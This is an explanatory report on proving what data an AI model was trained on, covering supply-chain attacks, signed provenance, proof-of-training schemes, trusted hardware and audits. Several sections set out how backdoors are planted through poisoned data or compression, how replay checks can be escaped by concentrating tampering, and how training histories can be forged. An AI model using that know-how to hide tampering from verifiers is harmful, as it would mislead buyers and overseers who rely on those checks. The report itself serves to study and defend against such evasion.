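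Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the poisoned cache. The malware searched the memory of the machine running the workflow, found the identity token, and used it to publish packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had caused the tests to fail. A second legitimate merge set off the same process. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

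All 84 had valid attestations. The attacker had signed them through Sigstore with TanStack's real token, so the records named the correct platform, repository and workflow. Nobody had stolen a password or a long-lived key. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, describes malware published "under a trusted identity".

The malware collected credentials from the computers of people who installed it. If a victim maintained other npm packages, the malware published infected versions of those too. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral.

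An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own. It could not delete most of the bad versions because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on, and npm's staff took hours to remove them. Linsley thought TanStack had been lucky, because a more careful attacker would have left the tests working and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

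### What would have stopped it

Several reports said the packages had met SLSA Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2, and that the attack broke all three isolation rules. SLSA describes the attestations as an accurate record of what the platform observed. They were accurate about the platform, repository and workflow, but a user who took them to mean that the packages contained only TanStack's code would have been wrong.

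SLSA then goes through the controls that might have helped. Most of them have some counterpart for training data.

| Control | Effect on the TanStack attack | Counterpart for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Would have blocked the poisoned cache and kept signing credentials away from the build | A platform on which one training run cannot change another's stored data or reach the signing key |
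| Source records showing who reviewed each change | Little, because the malicious code arrived through the cache and TanStack never merged it | Signed entries from the clinics and engineers, but nothing comparable for most web pages |
| Policy on who may build a package | None, because the expected workflow did build it | A list of the corpora, clinics and signers that the buyer accepts |
| Monitoring | An alert about packages published from failed runs could have exposed it within minutes | An alert when counts or hashes change between filtering and training |
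| Independent rebuilding | A clean build would have differed from the malicious one | Repeating the filtering or compression, though repeating the training is rarely practical |

Isolation is the most direct defence against this attack, and a large AI developer could adopt it without new research. It would not have helped much three weeks later, when an attacker republished 32 of Red Hat's packages with malware. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports that this attacker took over a GitHub account, added code outside the project's normal history and started the existing release process. Those packages had valid attestations too. Even perfect isolation does not stop a platform from building malicious code submitted through an authorised account. Source records would have been more useful there, provided users had a policy of rejecting unreviewed code.

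Source records work well for training data from the clinics, whose staff can sign for and review each export, but poorly for web data, where the developer can record only who chose the crawl and who checked a sample.

Linsley complained that once a project has set up automatic publishing with identity tokens, nobody reviews individual releases. npm has since added such a review. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it, preferably from a trusted device. Since September, a malware scan must finish before a maintainer can approve a version, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A developer could likewise require the head of training to approve each dataset before a run loads it. This approval would add little beyond another signature unless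 that person saw the counts, the changes and the results of the checks.

None of these controls deals with a dishonest producer. SLSA's list of threats includes a software producer who deliberately writes harmful code, with the acknowledgment that SLSA cannot directly prevent this. If the hospital's developer knows about the fourth clinic and leaves it out of the statement, an isolated platform will sign the false statement just as it would a true one.

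### Rebuilding what someone else has signed

Independent rebuilding comes closest to testing whether a build record is true. Someone with no connection to the producer takes the same source code, builds it on a separate machine and compares the result with the published package.

A separate build from the source code could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. SolarWinds sold network management software to companies and governments. The attackers got into its build system and inserted malicious code while the software was being built. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* notes that they did not break in through a flaw in the product's code. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate and sent it to customers as an ordinary update, so the attackers did not need the signing key, although CoSAI mentions the case as an example of a leaked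 key. The code in SolarWinds' repository remained clean, so a separate build from it would not have matched the update.

Rebuilding works only if two honest builds give identical files. Volunteers on Debian, a free operating system, spent about ten years removing differences such as timestamps, and can now reproduce over 96% of the packages in one recent release. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines whether compressed AI models can be reproduced in the same way. Many people run a compressed copy of a model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller machine. The original developer may have signed the full weights, but a third party often makes the compressed copy.

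A third party that compresses a signed model can sign the compressed copy. That signature proves who published the copy, but not that it came from the signed original without other changes, since someone who planted a backdoor during compression could also sign the result. Checking this requires repeating the compression and comparing hashes.

Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything someone else would need to reproduce its file. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of them, but none of the 198 fully described the computing environment, such as the compiler and type of processor, which the file format has no place to record.

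Even these seemingly trivial details change the weights. A compiler setting determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the difference sometimes changes a weight. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four models using only what the publisher had disclosed, and matched only one file. When they also supplied the compiler setting and the list of how much each part of the model had been compressed, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard type of processor. Using the setting that makes different machines produce the same result barely affected the quality of the one model they tested for this.

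Liu and Tsai say their zero out of 198 is a finding about record-keeping. A determined checker could guess the missing settings, and at least three of the files can be reproduced that way. But if a guess failed, the checker couldn't tell whether the mismatch came from tampering or from a different compiler. If the hospital's developer compresses the model to fit the hospital's machines, it should record these settings at the time, which takes almost no effort. It should also keep the calibration data, a set of measurements that guides the rounding. When Liu and Tsai recalculated those measurements for one model from the same text, they got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed file.

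A developer can make filtering reproducible in a similar way. Given the clinics' original files, the software version and the settings, an examiner could remove the duplicates again and check that the same 40,000 notes remained. That would test the record of changes directly, but it would not reveal problems in the original files, just as repeating the compression of a model with a backdoor reproduces the backdoor without exposing it.

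### Nikon's certificates

Some cameras sign photographs as they take them, following the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard. This seems to remove the problem of not knowing what happened to a file before it was first hashed. News organisations can use the signature to check that a picture came from a camera.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way to bypass it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera could combine several images, including one taken by a camera without C2PA signing, and would sign the result as authentic. Horshack also obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated image.

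The cryptography had worked correctly. The camera held a genuine certificate, and nobody altered the file after it was signed. The fault was that the camera signed whatever picture it produced without checking that all of it had come through the lens with the feature switched on.

Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that photographers who already had certificates could still sign images. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The revocation also withdrew Nikon's support from genuine photographs signed with those certificates. According to heise online's *Photo news*, some websites that check C2PA signatures continued to accept the false images.

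A clinic whose record system signed each finished note would have the same problem with pasted-in machine text. The hospital should find out what the system checks before it signs a note, not only how it protects the key. The hospital should also require each signature to record the version of the software that made it. If someone later found a fault in one version, the developer could identify the affected notes without discarding all 40,000. The hospital would also need to check for revoked certificates again after buying the model, because a signature valid on the day of the sale may not stay valid.

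## Can a developer prove that a model was trained on the declared data and nothing else?

The developer needs evidence from the training run itself to show that the model was trained only on the declared data. A signature on the hashes of the 40,000 notes and the model file does not show that the model was trained on those notes.

One way of collecting this evidence now works at modest cost on models with up to 2 billion parameters. It repeats only a sample of the training run, so it will probably miss undeclared data used in only a few training steps. Special hardware can cover the whole run, but then the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machines.

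### Publishing the data

The simplest approach is to publish the training data and let anyone inspect it. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) describes a recent example, a language model with about nine billion parameters that the European consortium OpenEuroLLM announced on 2 December. OpenEuroLLM released the weights, earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the code, the training logs and the data for the main training phase. It is still preparing the data from the final phase for publication. It planned to train the model on 10 trillion tokens and has documented their sources.

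Other developers publish less. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the developers of EuroLLM-22B, another European model, published the fine-tuning data but only described the pretraining datasets in a report.

With open data, the hospital could search for its own test items, and a patient could search for her record. Researchers can also study where a model's abilities come from. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) divided part of the training data of an open model, OLMo3-7B, into 576 types of text and estimated how much each influenced the model's answers. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning depended on different parts of the data. Making the model forget an influential topic, such as literature for social reasoning, lowered its score on the matching test more than random removals did.

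Publishing a model's data and code does not prove that they produced its weights, as Aguirre and Millet point out. Even an honest developer can name the wrong dataset, as happened with pythia-2.8b-deduped.

Most commercial developers refuse to publish their training data because doing so could lead to copyright lawsuits and help competitors. The hospital's developer has a better reason to refuse, since the hospital's notes describe patients.

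Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, offers a compromise in which developers publish standard records about their data instead of the data itself. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a new type of record for models. Each model's record refers to a separate record for each dataset, gives token counts and shares, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. A buyer's software could read the record and compare it with those for other models.

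Sourcelume does not judge whether the claims in a record are true. Its chair, Jamie Goodyear, says in *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) that a signed record "isn't an endorsement — it's accountability".

### Proof of learning

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the results are close. Someone who had stolen only the final weights would have no checkpoints to show. The scheme works only if forging them takes at least as much work as real training.

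Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history with less computation, which Choi and colleagues summarise. An attacker can create artificial training data that moves the weights from one invented checkpoint to the next, so that repeating the training seems to confirm the false history. An attacker can also start from weights already close to the stolen ones, or falsify only some of the checkpoints, since the verifier has the resources to test very few.

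Proof of learning also assumes an opponent who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding part of its data has already paid for a real training run and may be willing to spend more to disguise it.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues designed their 2023 method, proof of training data, for this harder case. The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and checkpoints. To prevent forgery with artificial data, the method requires the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would change the order, so the developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit the weights.

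The verifier then relies on a temporary memorization effect: models predict text best shortly after training on it. For each item, the verifier subtracts the model's loss on that item from its average loss on text kept out of training. The difference should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the item. If a developer has invented a checkpoint by averaging two others, the peak is missing. This test takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and the verifier repeats training only where something looks suspicious.

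In experiments on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the method could distinguish honest training from a run that secretly skipped 5% of the declared data. It was much worse at detecting secret additions, because a verifier cannot test the model's memory of text the verifier does not know about. Even when Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to one segment of the run, the memory test did not detect the addition, although the weights moved unusually far in that segment. The weights also moved unusually far after a 5% addition of computer code, which differed from the rest of the data.

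Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was roughly 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own output, because the developer cannot fix that data in advance.

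### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses, published by Liu and Sharma in September 2026, describes a program that runs alongside the training software and records every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. In each step, the training software reads a batch of text and adjusts the weights once.

1. Before training, the program stores hashes of the starting weights and of the code that performs a step. It also measures the size of the code, because a developer could otherwise hide training text inside it.
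2. Before each step, it records fingerprints of the weights, the batch and the optimiser state, a set of running values that help determine how far each weight moves.
3. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
4. It uses a hash of the record to decide at random whether to replay the step. In a replay, it runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the results.
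5. It adds a signed entry containing the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed. Each signing key works only once.
6. Later, a verifier checks the signatures and replay results, confirms that every step started where the last one ended, and compares the delivered weights with the record.

The developer learns whether the program will replay a step only after that step's result is recorded, so the developer cannot limit honest behavior to the steps that will be replayed.

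The weight fingerprint has to be quick to compute, so the program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed set of random numbers, which produces a much smaller block, and hashes that. A developer could in principle find a change to the weights that leaves the smaller block the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter many weights.

The batch fingerprint would help check the exclusion claim. The program computes a short code for every run of consecutive tokens of a set length. The hospital could compute the same codes for its test items and search the record for them without seeing the notes. If the developer had changed one abbreviation in an item, codes for the rest could still match, but the search would miss a complete paraphrase. The codes also create a privacy risk for clinical notes, since anyone with the record could test guesses about what a patient's note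 said. The developer should therefore show the record only to an examiner bound by confidentiality.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Replaying 1% of steps almost always detected added, removed or substituted text in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. That test used two processors, whereas large commercial runs use thousands, so the added time and memory at that scale are unknown.

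### How much can escape a replay?

Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the training steps in their detection tests, but a dishonest developer would be more likely to concentrate it. If replaying an altered step always exposes it, and the program chooses each step for replay independently with probability *p*, the chance that *k* altered steps all go undetected is (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Altered steps | Chance of escape, 1% of steps replayed | Chance of escape, 10% replayed |
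|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% |
| 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Suppose the hospital's developer declares 40,000 notes, secretly adds another 3,000, and trains on 100 notes per step. If it puts the extra notes in their own batches, they take up 30 steps and have a 74% chance of escaping detection. If it mixes them evenly through the run, they affect all 430 steps, and that chance falls to about 1.3%.

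The hospital could solve this problem for fine-tuning by asking the developer to replay all 430 steps, which would roughly double the compute for that short stage. Replaying all of pretraining, where a small addition is most worrying, would take far too much compute. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, each step used 491,520 tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents would have fitted into one step. Because the researchers had scattered those documents, it is unclear whether putting them all in one step would plant a lasting backdoor. If it did, replaying 1% of the steps would miss the attack 99 times out of 100.

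Liu and Sharma argue that a dishonest developer could not keep retraining until it escaped detection, because at a 1% replay rate this would take about 100 full runs. The simple formula gives that figure for a developer that alters about 460 steps, but one that alters a single step would probably escape on its first attempt.

Their formal guarantee is weaker than the simple formula implies. During a replay, the program compares the weight fingerprint, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. Training on undeclared text would normally change the optimiser state, so the replay would expose it. But a developer might alter only the weights while preserving the fingerprint. The replay would then detect the change only if the randomly chosen weight was one of those altered.

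For example, if a hidden change affected 1,000 weights out of 2 billion, a 1% replay rate would give a 1 in 200 million chance of catching it at any one step. Even 500 such steps would almost certainly go undetected. The proof therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can find changes of this kind.

Changing a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint seems to be hard. Liu and Sharma tried this on a 100-million-parameter model, and the system detected every attempt they report. In another test, the changes that escaped detection had almost no effect on the model's output. These results are encouraging, but an attacker with more time and a larger model might do better.

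### What Training Witnesses takes on trust

The recording program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code, and they assume the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. If that assumption fails, the developer can forge the whole record. Their mathematical proof instead assumes a slower version in which the program proves cryptographically that it ran correctly. The low overheads come from the version with scrambled code.

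The software has not had a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma gave it to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and told the agent to forge a record. The agent failed in eight hours of continuous work, but that is a light test for software that all the other evidence depends on.

Someone must also register each training attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer who sees that an altered step has been chosen for replay could abandon the run and start again.

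Finally, the verifier needs the starting weights. The hospital's model was fine-tuned from the pretrained model, so a record of fine-tuning cannot rule out undeclared data in pretraining. The developer would need a record for each stage. If it had started from another company's weights, that company would also have to provide a record of how it trained them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, the developer could prove that running a certain training program on the notes with a certain hash produced the delivered weights, while keeping both the notes and the program private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking such a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the training. If the proof covered every step, an addition of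 any size would be detectable.

Producing the proof takes most of the computation, because the developer has to translate each calculation into equations that the proof system can check. One existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. At that rate, the 430 steps in the hospital example would take about 30 hours, though the time would depend on the length and number of notes in each batch. For large training runs, the proposal cites an estimate that proving the computation would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

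Existing proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model. The processors used for training round their results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. Proof systems use exact arithmetic, so developers have to convert the model before proving anything about it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking samples of the real, rounded calculation instead. The developer would first commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure. An auditor would then choose random items from the data, and the developer would prove that it had run one full step on them correctly. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. Without this device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened.

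The auditor could later challenge any step. The developer would repeat that step and prove that randomly chosen numbers from the calculation matched the earlier hashes. If 1% of the numbers in the calculation were wrong, the chance of missing the error after checking 4,605 of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2–10% to the roughly $100 million budget for training Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the extra cost comes from making the processors give identical results every time, an overhead they measured on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000, so an auditor would mostly ask for proofs of parts of a step.

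Most of these figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a first working version is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the central calculation in training, which works out how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet done this for a full language model with ordinary rounding. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that send each token through only some of their weights, although both are increasingly important in leading systems.

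The proposal would still miss small additions, because the auditor checks only samples. If a developer trained on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks would detect this with probability 1 − *α*⁻Q. Seven checks would give a 99% chance of detecting a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 would give the same chance of detecting a 10% addition. But the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model in that experiment. By the same formula, a 99% chance of detecting an addition of that size would take nearly three million checks.

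### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment avoids sampling because the processor attests to the whole computation. The environment isolates a program from other software on the machine, including software the machine's owner controls, and signs a report of what code ran. For training, the code would hash the data as it loaded it and the weights when it finished. The hospital would check that a genuine processor signed the report, that the code was the expected training program, and that both hashes matched the developer's statement. The environment can keep the notes secret throughout.

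This resembles the isolation that SLSA requires for software builds, except that a chip, rather than the company that runs the build platform, enforces it. The hospital would still need someone to inspect the training program, because isolation would not stop the program from downloading extra text if it were written to do so.

Aguirre and Millet demonstrated a related approach in 2024 with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip recorded hashes of the machine's software as the machine started, then linked the inputs of a fine-tuning run to the finished weights. The prototype required publicly available data, so the hospital's developer could not have used it for private clinical notes. It also worked only for fine-tuning and had not had an outside audit. Aguirre and Millet had not addressed how to detect poisoned data.

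In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys that sign these reports. They attached a device to the server's memory and observed the encrypted data passing through it. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report falsely stating that a protected environment ran the approved code. The attack affected recent server processors from Intel and AMD, and the researchers showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's protections for AI processors.

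Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. These replies make sense for a company that rents a server and mainly fears other software on it. They are less reassuring to the hospital, because the developer whose claim the hospital wants to check may own the servers and employ the people who can open them.

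The hospital could ask the developer to train in an independent company's data centre and have that company confirm where the machines were and who had access to them. The report would then depend on the honesty of both the data centre and the chip maker, which may be acceptable for a hospital purchase. For agreements between countries, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see the reliance on a handful of chip makers as a serious weakness, and they expect purpose-built verification hardware to take six to ten years.

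### What a perfect proof would leave open

If these problems were solved, the developer could prove that training on 40,000 committed notes and the four declared corpora produced the hospital's model. The custody log ends when the training software loads the files, and the proof would link that log to the model file the hospital received. The proof would also reveal any edit to the weights after training, because the hospital's file would no longer match the output of the proven training run.

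But if 3,000 of the committed notes came from the fourth clinic under another clinic's name, the proof would still be valid. It would show that the model learned from exactly those notes, but the claim about their origin would be false. The proof would also be valid if a program wrote some of the notes, or if someone planted false diagnoses in a clinic's records before the export. Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for systems that fetch information from websites. Such a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

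The proof would not support the rights claim either. Secrecy can also make bad data harder to find. If LAION had published a zero-knowledge proof instead of its list of addresses, outsiders could not have searched the dataset for illegal images. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that developers could also prove what a public classifier found in a random sample of the committed data. That would help with content the classifier recognises, but it would make some errors.

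The hospital therefore still needs an examiner to inspect the notes and compare them with the clinics' own records. A proof of training would at least guarantee that the examiner was looking at the data the model was trained on.

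## Who should check an attestation, and who should answer if it is false?

The hospital could accept the developer's statement that its staff have compared the 40,000 notes with the clinics' own records, or ask for a report from an auditor the developer hires. It could also rely on an evaluator who works inside the company, or on a government inspector.

| Checker | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who can hold back the findings | Claims within reach |
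|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whatever it chooses to look at | Developer | Developer | All five in principle, but no outsider tests them |
| An auditor the developer hires | Files and records covered by the contract, and the clinics' replies | Developer | Developer, unless the contract sends the report to the hospital | Origin, integrity, known test items and the paperwork for rights. Binding needs evidence from the training run. |
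| An evaluator inside the company | Internal systems and staff, within an agreed scope | Sometimes the developer, sometimes the evaluator's own funders | Developer, through redactions and limits on scope | Potentially all five, except for what happened at the clinics |
| A public inspector | Whatever the law lets it demand, including from suppliers | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The agency | All five, if it has the skills. Courts settle disputes about rights. |

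For a single purchase, the hired auditor is the most realistic choice, as long as the auditor contacts the clinics directly and the hospital receives the full report.

### What an auditor promises

Accountants also check statements that are not financial accounts, such as a company's report of its carbon emissions. The international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, distinguishes two levels of confidence. For *reasonable assurance*, an auditor collects enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the developer's account of its data is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the account is wrong. An auditor who checks less is less likely to find a problem, so the hospital should read the list of procedures before the conclusion.

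For limited assurance on the clinical notes, the auditor would mostly ask the engineer how the three files were combined, read the three agreements and check that the counts add up to 40,000. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also draw notes at random from the training file and ask the clinics to find each one in their record systems. The clinics removed the names, so they would need to have kept a private list linking each note to its original.

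A fairly small sample can expose a large undeclared batch. If 3,000 of the 40,000 notes came from a fourth clinic, each note drawn has a 7.5% chance of being one of them. The chance that a sample of *n* notes misses them all is about 0.925ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 39 notes and below 1% at 60. Rarer notes require a much larger sample. The auditor would need to draw about 480 notes to have a 95% chance of including one of 250 planted notes. If the attacker had planted them in a clinic's own system, even drawing one would not expose it, because it would match its record.

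The auditor also has to sample from both the training file and the clinics' records. Starting from the file can reveal notes that should not be there, but to find notes that the developer dropped, the auditor has to start from the records and look for them in the file. Neither sample would expose a separate folder that the developer never declared, so auditors also search invoices, storage accounts and training logs for signs of data missing from the official list.

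The auditor should write to the clinics directly, because a developer that forwards the letters could also write the replies. This could also expose a forged agreement, but a lawyer would still have to examine whether each clinic had the right to sign.

### Auditors who did not do the work

An auditor's report can also be false. In May 2025 the FDA said it would reject all study data from two medical device testing laboratories in China after finding falsified or otherwise invalid results. Device makers hire such laboratories to produce evidence for regulators, so those that had used these two could no longer rely on the tests they had bought.

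In an earlier case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found in May 2024 that the accounting firm BF Borgers had failed to follow auditing standards in work that clients used in more than 1,500 filings. Staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. Some papers recorded planning meetings that had never taken place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies.

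The hospital could make this kind of fraud harder by asking for the working papers along with the report, to see which notes the auditor sampled, who at each clinic looked them up, and when. It could then call one of the clinics to confirm this. It could also choose the auditor itself and have the developer pay, so that the auditor did not depend on the developer for its next job.

The hospital may also struggle to recover its losses from a careless auditor. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts in other states have since taken different views. The hospital can reduce the uncertainty by having the audit contract name it as an intended user of the report.

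### The US government's self-attestation form

The US government has tried using signed statements in place of audits when it buys software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* traces the form for these statements to a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. In September 2022, the White House budget office told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create the form.

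A software company used CISA's self-attestation form to attest that it followed secure development practices, including taking reasonable steps to check the security of outside code and capturing provenance information (McDermott Will & Emery, *CISA Self-Attestation Form Clarifies Secure Software Requirements*). GSA (2024), the government's main purchasing agency, warned on its version that wilfully providing false information could break federal law. Breaking that law carries a sentence of up to five years in prison.

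Drafts of CISA's form required the signature of the chief executive or chief operating officer, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* reports that the final version also let the chief executive designate another employee with authority to bind the company. A company could submit a third-party assessment instead of a signed form.

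A company did not need a separate attestation for outside software it built into its product. According to Mondaq, this appeared to spare companies from collecting statements from their suppliers. The same rule would seriously weaken a form for training data, because the developer would not need statements from the clinics.

Vought, the director of the budget office, cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling it part of a set of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still use the form. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write collection of the form into the government's purchasing rules.

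Vought also objected that the policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored threats from hardware. The hardware complaint is fair, since the form covered only software. The evidence that the form was burdensome is weaker. CISA estimated that completing the proposed version would take about 3.3 hours, according to JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers*. That estimate covers only completing the form, though, and a company without good security practices would have had to spend far more to sign it honestly. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes that the software industry group SAFECode did not find the attestation especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework.

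### Settlements over false security claims

A company that makes false security claims to the government can face a lawsuit with or without the form. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered.

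The Justice Department announced several such settlements over cybersecurity in 2025.

| Defendant | What the government alleged | Settlement | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | It sold gene-sequencing systems with security weaknesses while claiming that their software met cybersecurity standards | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | Raytheon used an internal system without required security controls for work on 29 defence contracts | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
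| MORSECORP | It failed to meet security requirements and left an inflated score on record | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | It submitted a score for a campus-wide system that did not exist | $875,000 | $201,250 |

Illumina settled without a finding of liability. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into its machines. A buyer could similarly argue that a false statement about training data is a breach even if the model has not yet harmed anyone.

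MORSECORP, a defence contractor, scored itself 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The two scores show how far a self-assessment can differ from an outside check. But the outside check did not protect the government straight away, because the consultant reported to MORSECORP.

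Insiders started all four cases and received between 18% and 23% of the settlements. Nobody at the Defense Department could have recognised Georgia Tech's fictional system from the score alone. Training data attestations have the same problem, because the people most likely to know about a fourth clinic work for the developer or for that clinic.

The False Claims Act protects federal money. It could apply if the developer sold its model to a veterans' hospital, but a private hospital that lost its own money would normally have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. The private hospital would have a stronger case if it could point to a specific false statement, such as "three clinics supplied all 40,000 notes".

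### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

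These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a report that Anthropic had written in August, and Anthropic could have stopped the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had worked only from its report.

METR's next assessment shows that a company can withhold much of the evidence even without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also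 dropped a planned check midway through, in which METR was to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities.

METR disclosed both the redactions and the cancelled check, so readers at least know what is missing. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator can therefore have a reason to please a developer even if the developer doesn't pay it.

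OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access requests that were refused.

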